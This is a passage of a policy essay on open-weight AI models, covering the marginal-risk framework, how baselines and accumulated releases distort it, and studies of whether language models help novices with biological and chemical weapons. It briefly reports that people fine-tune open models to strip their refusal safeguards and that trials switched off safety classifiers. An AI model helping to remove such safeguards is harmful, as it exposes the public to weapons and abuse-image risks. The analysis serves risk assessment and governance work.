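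The second example is a limit on fine-tuning. A company can enforce one on its own servers, where it sees the customer's training data. Someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune them without going through the developer, so the developer cannot refuse. A law could forbid certain kinds of fine-tuning, but the authorities would seldom know when someone broke it.

The writers also describe two lines of research that might eventually help. In the first, a developer splits a model's abilities between its weights and a separate store of documents that the model consults when it answers. The developer could then publish the weights and keep the dangerous documents private. Such models adapt less well to new contexts, and users need the documents to get the model's full knowledge. In the second, developers train a model to perform badly if anyone tampers with its weights, but these methods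 were still immature and made models slower, less stable or worse at harmless tasks.

### "No single correct answer"

The chapter closes by advising governments considering regulation to look for evidence of marginal risk, keep monitoring as the technology changes, and weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits. It does not recommend any particular rule. It states that "there is no single correct answer" and that governments are likely to reach different conclusions depending on their priorities, the model and how the developer releases it.

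The chapter does not recommend for or against restricting open weights, partly because the report's mandate forbids policy recommendations. Leaving that choice to governments is also reasonable, because their interests differ. A country with no leading AI company may value open weights because they reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers, while a country with several such companies loses less by restricting them. NTIA had decided the previous summer to monitor open models while keeping the option of restricting certain classes of weights, but another government could have acted sooner on the same evidence.

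Different priorities explain only some of the disagreement, however. People also disagree about whether open release makes the market for models more or less concentrated, a factual question that better research could narrow. The chapter is not entirely consistent on this point. It calls the effect on competition an evidence gap, but a page or two later, in its advice to policymakers, it says open-weight models have "strong benefits" for competition "at least in some parts" of the AI ecosystem. The qualification presumably refers to the firms that make applications.

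The International AI Safety Report also notes that the risks of open-weight models may rise or fall over time. More capable open models are more useful to attackers, but AI may also become more reliable, and defenders can use it too. Governments may therefore need to reassess the risks with each new generation of models.

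## Marginal risk as the agreed measure, and its weak points

In the 2025 Report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that, since the Interim Report, a "high-level consensus has emerged" on judging openness by its marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. The principle is sensible, but the result depends heavily on what one compares the model with, and many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

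### What the experts agreed on

Bengio's team cited three 2024 works for the consensus. The first is the NTIA report. The second is *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which gathered experts with a wide range of views to look for common ground. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* reported that the conflict between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps was receding. The third is *Open Horizons*, by Seger and O'Dell for the British think tank Demos.

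Three works are a small sample, but the names on them are good evidence that people who started from different positions came to agree. Elizabeth Seger had led the 2023 paper which argued that some future models might be too dangerous to publish. She then co-wrote the Carnegie paper with Peter Henderson and Aviya Skowron, who had worked on the more favourable paper by Kapoor and colleagues. But Seger contributed to two of the three works. All three also come from American or British institutions, so we cannot tell from them whether researchers in China or India agreed.

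The agreement was also only about which question to ask, namely how much risk open models add. People who expect them to add hardly any and people who expect them to add a great deal can both accept that question. It had already appeared in Stanford HAI's policy brief *Governing Open Foundation Models* in December 2023.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues based their framework on threat modelling, a practice from computer security in which engineers work out who might attack a system, and how, before they decide how to protect it. Anyone who wants to assess the risk of an open model goes through six steps:

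1. Name the threat. This means saying which misuse is at issue, how people would carry it out and who they are, since a lone hacker and a government have very different resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Fraudsters sent convincing emails long before they had chatbots.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, such as spam filters, or laws against distributing certain images.
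4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given the answers so far. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds nothing, and a fraudulent email that the spam filter catches adds little.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, including with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

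They tried the framework on two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. The table summarises their analysis, which dates from February 2024.

| Step | Searching software for security flaws | Turning photos into sexual images without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups who target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have used automated tools for years | People already used photo editors and face-swapping software; one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 images |
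| Existing defences | Several layers of protection, and rewards for people who report flaws | Websites can take images down, but the software is everywhere |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of success with an open model | Vast numbers of images, and documented harm to victims |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Hard, because many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
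| Assumptions | Defenders keep their lead in tools and invest in them | People will go on misusing the models already released |
| Conclusion | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

The table suggests that a government could reasonably worry about open image generators but not about open models that search for software flaws, at least in early 2024. People often treat both as a single risk, "misuse of open models".

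The researchers also checked seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, against the six steps, and judged the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot show by itself that open models have made society less safe.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged the framework's limits. It cannot determine whether a developer should release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and the drawbacks of withholding the model. It covers only risks that somebody has already thought of. It may show that developers of image models need to work with social media companies, but it cannot make them do so.

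### The baseline decides the answer

Marginal risk is a difference between two expected harms:

marginal risk = E(harm with the release) − E(harm without the release)

E stands for the expected value, the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A 1-in-1,000 chance that 10,000 people die counts as ten deaths.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to estimate marginal risk. Analysts divide a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into steps. They use historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement to estimate the probabilities and the damage without language models. They then estimate the same quantities for attackers who have a model, and subtract the first estimates from the second. The method works somewhat differently for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because those have no baseline without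 AI.

The formula's second term is a problem because somebody has to decide what the world would look like without the release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year attempt a certain fraud, and that 10 percent succeed without a model's help and 20 percent succeed with it. A developer publishes an open model, and all 1,000 people use a copy with its refusals removed, so 200 succeed. The next table shows how many would have succeeded without the release, depending on the baseline.

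| What people had before the release | Successful frauds before | After | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet alone | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| An equally capable closed model that turns away nine fraudsters in ten | 110 | 200 | 90 |
| An equally capable closed model that turns away half of them | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| An equally capable open model | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The release is the same in every row, but its marginal risk ranges from zero to 100 frauds. Two experts could agree on every fact about the model and still report different estimates of that risk.

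The middle rows show that an open model can add risk even if a closed model can do everything it can. A post on the OECD's website, *AI openness*, suggests that the marginal risk may be relatively small if closed commercial systems already offer the same capabilities. That is true only if criminals can also get those capabilities from the closed systems. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that a closed model is safe. If its safeguards are poor, publishing an equivalent open model adds less risk, as the fall from 90 frauds to 50 illustrates.

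Bengio and colleagues did not settle on one baseline in the 2025 Report. Their list of definitions compares any general-purpose model with "a relevant baseline", for instance technology without AI, while their main text compares open release with closed models or other technologies. The early biosecurity studies that the chapter cites gave some volunteers a chatbot and others only the internet, which measures what AI adds. To measure what openness adds, researchers would need at least one more comparison, between people who use a closed model with its safeguards and people who use an open one without them.

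Taken literally, the formula means comparing the release with the world as it is that day, including every model already available. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the question of whether the baseline should include the company's own earlier models or only those of its competitors, and whether it should include models that competitors are expected to release soon. If expected models count, a company can argue that its release makes no difference because a rival would publish something similar next month. The rival can argue the same, and each then behaves recklessly because it expects the other to.

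### The case of sexual images

The evidence of added harm is clearest for intimate images made without consent and for child sexual abuse material. The 2025 Report said that several studies had shown a significant increase in both because of the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI published in August 2022. It cited two works from 2023.

Lakatos, of the social media analysis firm Graphika, studied websites and apps that use AI to "undress" people in photographs. The study identified 34 providers, whose sites drew more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. Lakatos concluded that better and more accessible open image models were the main reason these services had grown from a niche on pornography forums into an online business. The number of visitors is only a rough guide to how many images people made, but it is strong evidence of demand.

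Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, of the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child protection charity Thorn, reported that in mid-2023 realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 percent of the child abuse files shared in a sample of offenders' online communities. The share had been growing since August 2022.

Neither study had a control group, because nobody can observe the same two years without Stable Diffusion. The claim that openness caused the increase therefore rests on when the increase happened and on what investigators know about the tools. Kapoor and colleagues found that Lakatos had not covered existing defences or stated the uncertainties, while Thiel and colleagues had addressed all six steps at least in part.

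The case that open models added to this risk is still fairly strong. Some risk already existed, since photo editors, face-swapping programs and the Telegram bot with its 100,000 images came earlier. But open models let people without any expertise produce such images of particular individuals. Companies that host closed image generators can block these requests, whereas users of an open model can easily get around its safeguards. Modified open models later became the main tools for making synthetic abuse material. That alone would show only which tools offenders prefer, but the number of such images also grew, which suggests that open models increased the total.

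The case may be clearer than others partly because a sexual image of a classmate is itself the harm, and the person who makes it only has to send it. Someone who gets instructions for a weapon still has to obtain materials and do difficult work, and may fail. The models used to make the images were also small enough to run on a phone, so a policy covering only the most powerful models would have missed them.

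It also shows how much marginal risk can depend on the baseline. A developer who publishes another image generator with weak safeguards today could truthfully say that it adds almost no risk, because people who want to make such images already have the tools. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue that it is inappropriate to compare a new model with every model already available, since some of those lack adequate safeguards and can do significant harm.

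### Fifteen small increases

The main objection to marginal risk, named after the story of the boiling frog, is that each release may add only a little to the current risk, but repeated small increases can bring the total to an unacceptable level that nobody approved. The 2025 Report itself raises this objection, citing the same Demos report that it cites for the consensus.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regulator permits any release that raises the current risk by no more than 10 percent, and that each new open model raises it by 5 percent. Every model passes, since its increase is only half the limit. But the increases compound, so after n releases the risk is 1.05ⁿ times its starting level. After 15 releases it has more than doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08).

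Suppose the regulator measures every model against the risk before the first release. The first model passes with a 5 percent increase, but the second fails because the two models together raise the risk by 10.25 percent (1.05² = 1.1025).

Percentages make the problem worse, because they allow larger additions as the risk grows. If the harm in the example starts at 100 deaths a year, the first release adds five deaths and the fifteenth adds nearly ten. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms for a related reason: a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. A limit of ten additional deaths per release would stop the sixteenth model in the example, but the yearly toll would already have doubled by then.

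The example is too simple in some respects. People tend to use the best model they can get, so ten similar open models may add little more risk than one. But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that some risks grow with the number of users. People can also do more harm by combining two models than with either alone.

Companies already reason in ways that could lead to this accumulation. As of October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) measured marginal risk at least partly against competitors' models, or left room to do so. OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones,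 provided this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Microsoft explicitly included existing open-weight models in its comparison.

The reasoning has some merit. If anyone can download a model without safeguards, strict safeguards on an equally capable closed model may inconvenience its customers without protecting anybody. A company that relies on this argument has to know how capable the other model is and how good its safeguards are. That is difficult to judge for a rival's closed model but should be easier for an open one, which the company can download and test. Open releases are therefore the most convenient excuse for lowering safeguards on other models, and perhaps the most legitimate.

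Comparisons of marginal risk can become circular, with developers of open models pointing to closed models that can already do the same things, and developers of closed models pointing to open ones with weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that this would seem odd in aviation, where no airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws a similar contrast with mature industries, which use preset criteria and a stable baseline to judge whether the risk that remains after precautions is acceptable. AI developers' baselines differ from one another and change over time, so the total risk could rise undetected.

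One principle of European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe, overall, as the best existing ones. Like marginal risk, this compares a new system with what already exists, but it permits no increase in risk, so small increases can't accumulate over successive systems. Applied strictly to open-weight models, such a rule would probably forbid any release that gave criminals even slight help, whatever its benefits.

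### Replies to the objection

The 2025 Report left a role for marginal risk, but said that companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk they will tolerate and then judge each addition against that limit. If the regulator in the example had set that limit at 150 deaths a year, the eighth release would pass, at 148 deaths, and the ninth would fail, at 155.

This stops the slow climb, but it requires an estimate of the total risk. Williams and colleagues explain that total risk is usually harder to measure than a difference in risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, and there is little evidence about them. Marginal risk was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid this problem. The reply therefore works best for harms that people can count, such as fraud or abusive images, and less well for an engineered pandemic, where naming a tolerable number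 of deaths is politically awkward and the probability is mostly guesswork.

Open weights also make the combined risk harder to reduce. When the total reaches the limit, a regulator can order the companies that host closed models to strengthen their safeguards, but it cannot change the eight open models already on people's computers. It can only refuse the ninth, whose developer may fairly complain that the model adds no more risk, in percentage terms, than each of the others did. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* advises developers to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Because open models cannot be recalled, that preparation has to happen before release or outside the model.

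Raman and colleagues are stricter about open weights, calling it "bad risk management policy" to make an open release depend on a comparison with the developer's previous one. They argue that using existing models as the baseline could easily make the overall risk grow exponentially. They want a margin of safety instead, because safeguards are unreliable and developers cannot withdraw the weights. For example, a company whose limit is the ability of a human expert in a dangerous field might set the limit for an open-weight model halfway to that level. This rule is easier to apply than an estimate of total deaths, but it doesn't account for how many people would misuse the model or what they could already do without it.

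The other reply in the 2025 Report is that defences also improve. If better fraud detection cuts the harm by 5 percent between one release and the next, each round multiplies the risk by 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975, and after 15 rounds it is slightly lower than at the start. Kapoor and colleagues include future defences in their fifth step for this reason. However, a developer who counts on defences that banks, schools or the police have yet to build is passing the burden of the release to them. The researchers also thought plausible defences would be hard to find for sexual images, the clearest case of added harm.

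Developers could modestly improve marginal risk reporting by saying which baseline they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found them inconsistent about this in their safety policies. A "pre-AI" baseline compares a model with the technology of, say, 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available. The pre-AI comparison becomes more artificial every year, and the post-AI comparison hides the risk that accumulates over successive releases. If developers reported both, readers could see how much risk a new model adds and how much has accumulated since the earlier baseline.

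### From "consensus" to "one approach"

Shortly after announcing the consensus, the 2025 Report notes in its advice to policymakers that most research at the time did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. The experts had agreed on a method before researchers had widely applied it. Their consensus does not establish whether the marginal risk is high or low, so anyone who cites it as reassurance or as a warning overstates what they agreed on.

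A year later, in the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues described marginal risk more cautiously. They called it "one approach" to assessing open-weight models, said it was "complex in practice", and no longer used the word "consensus" when discussing it. They explained that a model's effect on risk after release is hard to estimate because it depends so much on context. They also repeated the warning that increases in risk that are each acceptable can add up to a substantial one.

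The definition also changed slightly. In 2025, the comparison was with alternatives "such as closed models or other technologies". In 2026, it was with "existing models or other technologies", which clearly includes open models already in circulation. The new baseline fits the concept of marginal risk better because it measures the difference a release makes. However, it is also more exposed to the "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases in risk add up over successive releases. The 2025 Report had said that companies or regulators must first set a limit on tolerable risk. The 2026 section on open-weight models mentions decision-makers' tolerance for risk but does not repeat that instruction.

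The newer edition does not explain any of these changes. Its list of developments since the previous edition covers new models and the capability gap, but not how to measure risk. It still cites the NTIA report and the paper by Bateman and colleagues on marginal risk, so it had not rejected the sources for the earlier claim. On the danger of accumulation, it cites two works from 2025, one of which is about the choice of baseline. That criticism may have influenced the changes, or the passage may simply have been shortened. The text does not show whether experts had come to disagree about marginal risk, or whether the newer edition was describing more carefully an agreement that had always been limited.

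## Evidence on biological and chemical misuse, 2023 to 2026

The risk that open models add is hardest to estimate for biological and chemical weapons, because attacks are rare and researchers cannot have volunteers try to build a weapon. They instead use written plans, exam questions or harmless laboratory work to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with the tools they already had, usually the internet. Early studies found no significant uplift. Later ones found a large uplift on computer tasks and a small, uncertain one in the laboratory. Nearly all the studies tested closed models, so applying the results to open-weight models takes several further steps, only some of which researchers have measured.

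### A chatbot against the internet alone

The American research institute RAND had only 15 teams, of several types, plan a biological attack on paper. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) If the model had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64).

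With 15 teams, RAND could have detected only a very large effect, because one team with an unusually good biologist could shift a whole group's average. An earlier classroom exercise, in which students without scientific training got dangerous information from chatbots, had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the students would have done as well with a search engine.

Bengio's team had little evidence beyond this for the Interim Report of May 2024. The Interim Report concluded that general-purpose AI did not present "a clear current threat" in biology, and that future threats were hard to assess or rule out. It also noted that attackers need more than information, because producing and delivering an agent has historically taken specialised skill. No study had yet tested whether a model helps with laboratory work. The report did not assess chemical weapons because there was too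 little research.

### Better plans, but no novices

The 2025 Report, published that January, included results for o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. In OpenAI's own tests, evaluators preferred o1's plans to those of experts with a PhD 72 percent of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions to PhD-written ones 80 percent of the time, up from 55 percent for GPT-4. o1 was also better at finding errors in laboratory plans, with 73 percent accuracy compared with GPT-4's 57 percent. OpenAI concluded that o1 could meaningfully help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and raised its rating of the biological risk from low to medium.

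These tests compared one document with another and did not measure what a person could do with the document. OpenAI had not assessed how useful o1 was to novices. The 2025 Report noted that models often left out safety information, such as when to wear protective equipment, so a novice who followed the instructions might be the first person harmed. It also noted that no one had published a test of novices doing laboratory work with a model's help.

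The existing studies were difficult to compare because researchers defined "novice" differently. Some meant any member of the public, while others meant someone with a bachelor's degree in a relevant field. A model that adds nothing for a biology graduate might help an accountant considerably. The reverse could also be true if only the graduate knows what to ask.

The 2025 Report covered chemical weapons, but on thinner evidence. Its main example was a set of tools for designing less toxic molecules, which researchers had repurposed to design more toxic ones. This shows that the tools can be misused, but not that anyone could turn such a design into a weapon. The report criticized risk assessments for often concentrating on pandemics and overlooking chemical weapons and toxins. The 2026 Report found that chemical risks still received less attention than biological ones.

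### Three companies that "could not rule out" the risk

In 2025 three leading developers added safeguards to new closed models because of what the models might do in the hands of a would-be attacker. The First Key Update, which the UK government published that October, describes the decisions:

- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. It had not established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for dangerous capability, but could not rule out that further testing would show that it had.
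- OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as having "High capability" in biology. It lacked definitive evidence that they could help novices create biological weapons, but could not exclude it.
- Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after finding that the model knew enough about these weapons to count as an early warning sign.

The 2026 Report lists these decisions among the year's main developments. They show only that the tests could not rule out that the models were dangerous, which is weaker than a finding that they were.

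Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards if it triples a novice's chance of completing some task. The table shows four imaginary trials. Each interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the results, and a value of 1 means the model makes no difference.

| People in the trial | Best estimate of the effect | Interval | Does the model help? | Does it triple success? |
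|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 times | 0.3 to 5 | Unclear | Unclear |
| 500 | 1.2 times | 0.8 to 1.8 | Unclear | No |
| 500 | 2 times | 1.4 to 2.9 | Yes | No |
| 500 | 4 times | 3.2 to 5 | Yes | Yes |

The first trial's results from ten people supported both the statement that the model gave no significant uplift and the statement that a dangerous uplift could not be excluded. The early studies led to statements of the first kind and the company tests of 2025 to statements of the second, which makes the evidence appear to have changed more than it did. The change was partly real, because the models had improved, but the burden of proof had also shifted from whether anyone had shown that models help attackers in 2024 to whether companies could show that they don't in 2025.

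Anthropic compared people who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards with people who had only the internet, on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Gupta and colleagues report a 2.53-fold improvement with the model. Anthropic could not determine whether an uplift of that size on those tasks meant that the model had crossed its threshold. The trial was also probably small, since *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives 8 to 10 participants as an example of the size of earlier uplift studies.

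Results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about solving problems in the laboratory, also worried people. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it, though scores were low overall. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the leading model answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, while the virologists answered 22.1 percent correctly in their own areas of expertise. A novice who relied on the model would get wrong answers more often than right ones, and might not be able to tell them apart.

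The Key Update concluded overall that AI systems "could soon" help people develop biological weapons, but that the evidence was "limited and contested". Many studies had no peer review or independent replication, and experts still disagreed about whether the models would substantially help a realistic attacker. The Key Update's section on biological risk does not mention open-weight models.

Precaution made sense for the companies concerned because filters on a hosted model cost fairly little, and a company can remove them if later tests show little risk. A developer that publishes weights cannot rely on filters. Anthropic's stricter protections also included better security against theft of the weights, which is of no use to a company that publishes them. If such a company cannot rule out a serious risk, it has to withhold the model, change what the weights can do, or accept the risk permanently.

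### The laboratory trial of 2025

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that controlled studies and new tests suggested AI could help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone. They added that larger studies were needed to confirm this, and mentioned one whose results were pending, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A trial partly funded by the Forum appeared later that month and is probably the same one.

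For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

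The participants attempted five harmless tasks that together stood in for the skills needed to make a virus. They got a goal for each task but had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model.

The preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to be meaningful, since two more successes in the first group would have put it ahead.

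Too few people finished for the trial to show much about the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without a model and 40 percent with one. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with model access cutting the likelihood of success to about a quarter and with it more than doubling that likelihood.

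The results for individual tasks and steps were more informative. Growing cells was the only core task that many people completed. With a model, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent without one, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the model group.

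Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 percent and found an effect above 2.6 times unlikely. For the sequence of three tasks, they estimated an uplift of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35), lower than the 2.7 obtained by multiplying the single-task estimate across the three tasks.

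This combined analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers added it after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished. They disclosed this, and several versions of the statistical model produced broadly similar results. The results suggest that mid-2025 models probably helped novices somewhat but did not make them competent virologists.

The participants' own accounts fit this. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Participants with access to a model found it less useful by the eighth week than in the second, while those without access grew more convinced that it would have helped. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong answers in a task that required analyzing genetic sequences.

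The trial may understate how much models could help an attacker. People in the model group had only four hours of training in using models, and four in ten never gave a model a picture of their work. More practised users might get more out of the same models, although the participants who used them most did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because later models, or models connected to laboratory software, may help more.

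The trial may also overstate what models can do. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, some in simplified form. A real attacker would have to complete every step in full and in secret. The trial provides some evidence of how much models help with particular skills, but it cannot be used to estimate the probability that a novice with a model would produce a weapon, and the 5.2 percent figure is not such an estimate.

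### Exams, plans and newer models

Zhang and colleagues had 57 novices work on eight sets of difficult biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours each on the longest set. Those with access to several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Four of the sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of the four.

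The exact multiple needs some caution. The 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model, perhaps as an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that the average score quadrupled. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold improvement on one set of questions as the most extreme, and an ordinary average can't be higher than its largest component. Most people who did the written tasks were paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers. As the researchers point out, that gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave those without a model little reason to persist with hard questions. Even so, the effect is too large for these problems to account for all of it.

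The two experiments used models of about the same generation, yet one found an uplift of around 4 and the other of around 1.4. The figures measure different things, but the contrast is plausible. If a model can answer a question correctly, the novice only has to copy the answer down. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices who were using them. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the instructions without much manual skill, notice when something has gone wrong, and describe the problem well enough for the model to help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws the same distinction between digital analysis and physical work. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

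As evidence, written plans fall somewhere between exam answers and laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues, of Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had non-experts with a little relevant training write plans for attacks of all four kinds, each meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some used only a search engine, some had a model from the start, and some wrote a plan without a model and then revised it with one. Experts who did not know which group a plan came from scored its accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

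A difference counted as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter. Gupta and colleagues confirmed such an uplift only for radiological weapons. The instructions in some plans written with the model's help were rated comparable to an expert's, but the study did not confirm a material advantage over public tools for biological or chemical weapons. As with the earlier null results, this does not prove there was no advantage. The chemical weapons result is still one of the few controlled results available.

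Reflection AI, an open-weight developer, also ran a small trial of planning, reported in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The trial compared people using the company's new model, Beam, with people using Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available, and found no statistically significant difference. This comparison is useful for assessing what one more release adds, but a small trial could easily miss a moderate difference, and comparing two models cannot show how much either helps beyond what people could do with the internet alone.

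Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with models released in 2026. The best evidence on hands-on work therefore covers models that developers have since replaced, and the results appeared six months after the last session. A larger trial would take longer, so governments cannot expect laboratory evidence about the newest model before they act.

### Tools that design proteins and viruses

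Developers train specialised biological AI tools on data such as protein structures and genetic sequences, and scientists use them to predict how a molecule will behave or to design a new one. Some are versatile enough to count as general-purpose AI under the definition in the International AI Safety Reports. The designs these tools produce often fail, so a user normally needs a laboratory and the skill to test them. The tools are more likely to help an expert make a harmful agent more dangerous than to help a beginner make one.

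Bengio and colleagues report that most biological AI tools are open-weight, and cite two surveys. In the first, 23 percent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source, so about 14 percent of the highest-performing tools were both. In the second, only 3 percent of 375 tools had any safeguards.

The first survey's rating of misuse potential depends on how easily people can get a tool as well as what the tool can do, which partly explains why many of the high-risk tools are open. The rating is also a judgement about what somebody could do with a tool, not a record of misuse. The low share of tools with safeguards is more striking, although a tool that only predicts the shape of a protein may not need any.

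These tools are harder to protect than chatbots. A chatbot can refuse to discuss weapons and still be useful to nearly everyone, but designing a medicine may require the same ability as designing a toxin. Some developers have left data about dangerous viruses out of the training set, so that the model lacks the knowledge instead of refusing to share it. However, the 2025 Report describes cases in which other scientists later fine-tuned such models on the missing data for beneficial purposes. Other people with the data and the skill can restore the knowledge too.

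Chatbots may eventually let less skilled people use these design tools. Developers are adding interfaces that let a user request a design in plain language, and some AI agents can already operate the tools on their own. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much easier this makes the tools to use, and they consider the effect on overall risk unclear. If the effect proves large, the main concern could be a closed chatbot operating an open design tool, in which case only the chatbot's developer could refuse a request.

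### From closed models to open weights

Apart from Reflection AI's comparison, the main studies of general-purpose models tested mostly or only closed models. Concluding from these studies that open-weight models raise the risk of a biological attack requires a chain of claims. The table shows which of those claims researchers have measured.

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A leading model without safeguards helps novices with biology | Measured: a large effect on computer tasks, a small and uncertain one in the laboratory |
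| An open-weight model can give the same help | Assumed from scores on capability tests; no laboratory trial with novices |
| People can remove the open model's safeguards | Measured on several models |
| An attacker gets more from that model than from a closed one with its safeguards on | Not measured directly |
| The extra help is enough for someone to obtain materials, make a weapon and use it | Assumed, and disputed |

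The first claim carries over to open models surprisingly well. Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers, and Anthropic also tested its model without the relevant safeguards, so both experiments resemble the use of an equally capable open model with its protections removed. If an open model is as good at biology as the closed models of mid-2025, a reasonable first guess from the laboratory trial is that it would modestly improve a novice's performance on each task. For a better model, the trial provides only a starting point.

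The second claim depends on how far open models trail closed ones, which changes from month to month. The third claim is the best established of the five, at least for trained refusals. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests, the best result among the comparable open models the company considered. That figure is for the published model, before anyone modifies it.

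Marginal risk depends on the fourth claim, since an open model adds less risk where closed models are poorly protected. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting risky information from the models, despite the safeguards. But they were answering exam questions, which a safeguard may have had no reason to block, and most of them used models released before the stricter protections of 2025.

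Experts disagree most about the last claim. Some argue that a novice would still struggle to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures, even with a chatbot's help. Others expect models to help most where an attacker already has some expertise and needs to work faster. Bengio and colleagues describe this debate without settling it. They say it may stay unsettled for some time because laws and treaties restrict the most realistic experiments, publishing the results could help an attacker, and much of what governments know is classified.

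## Autumn 2025: a smaller capability gap and safeguards built into the weights

The UK government published the Second Key Update, written by Bengio's team, on 25 November 2025. The update states in one of its six highlights that open-weight models "lag less than a year behind leading closed-weight models ...".

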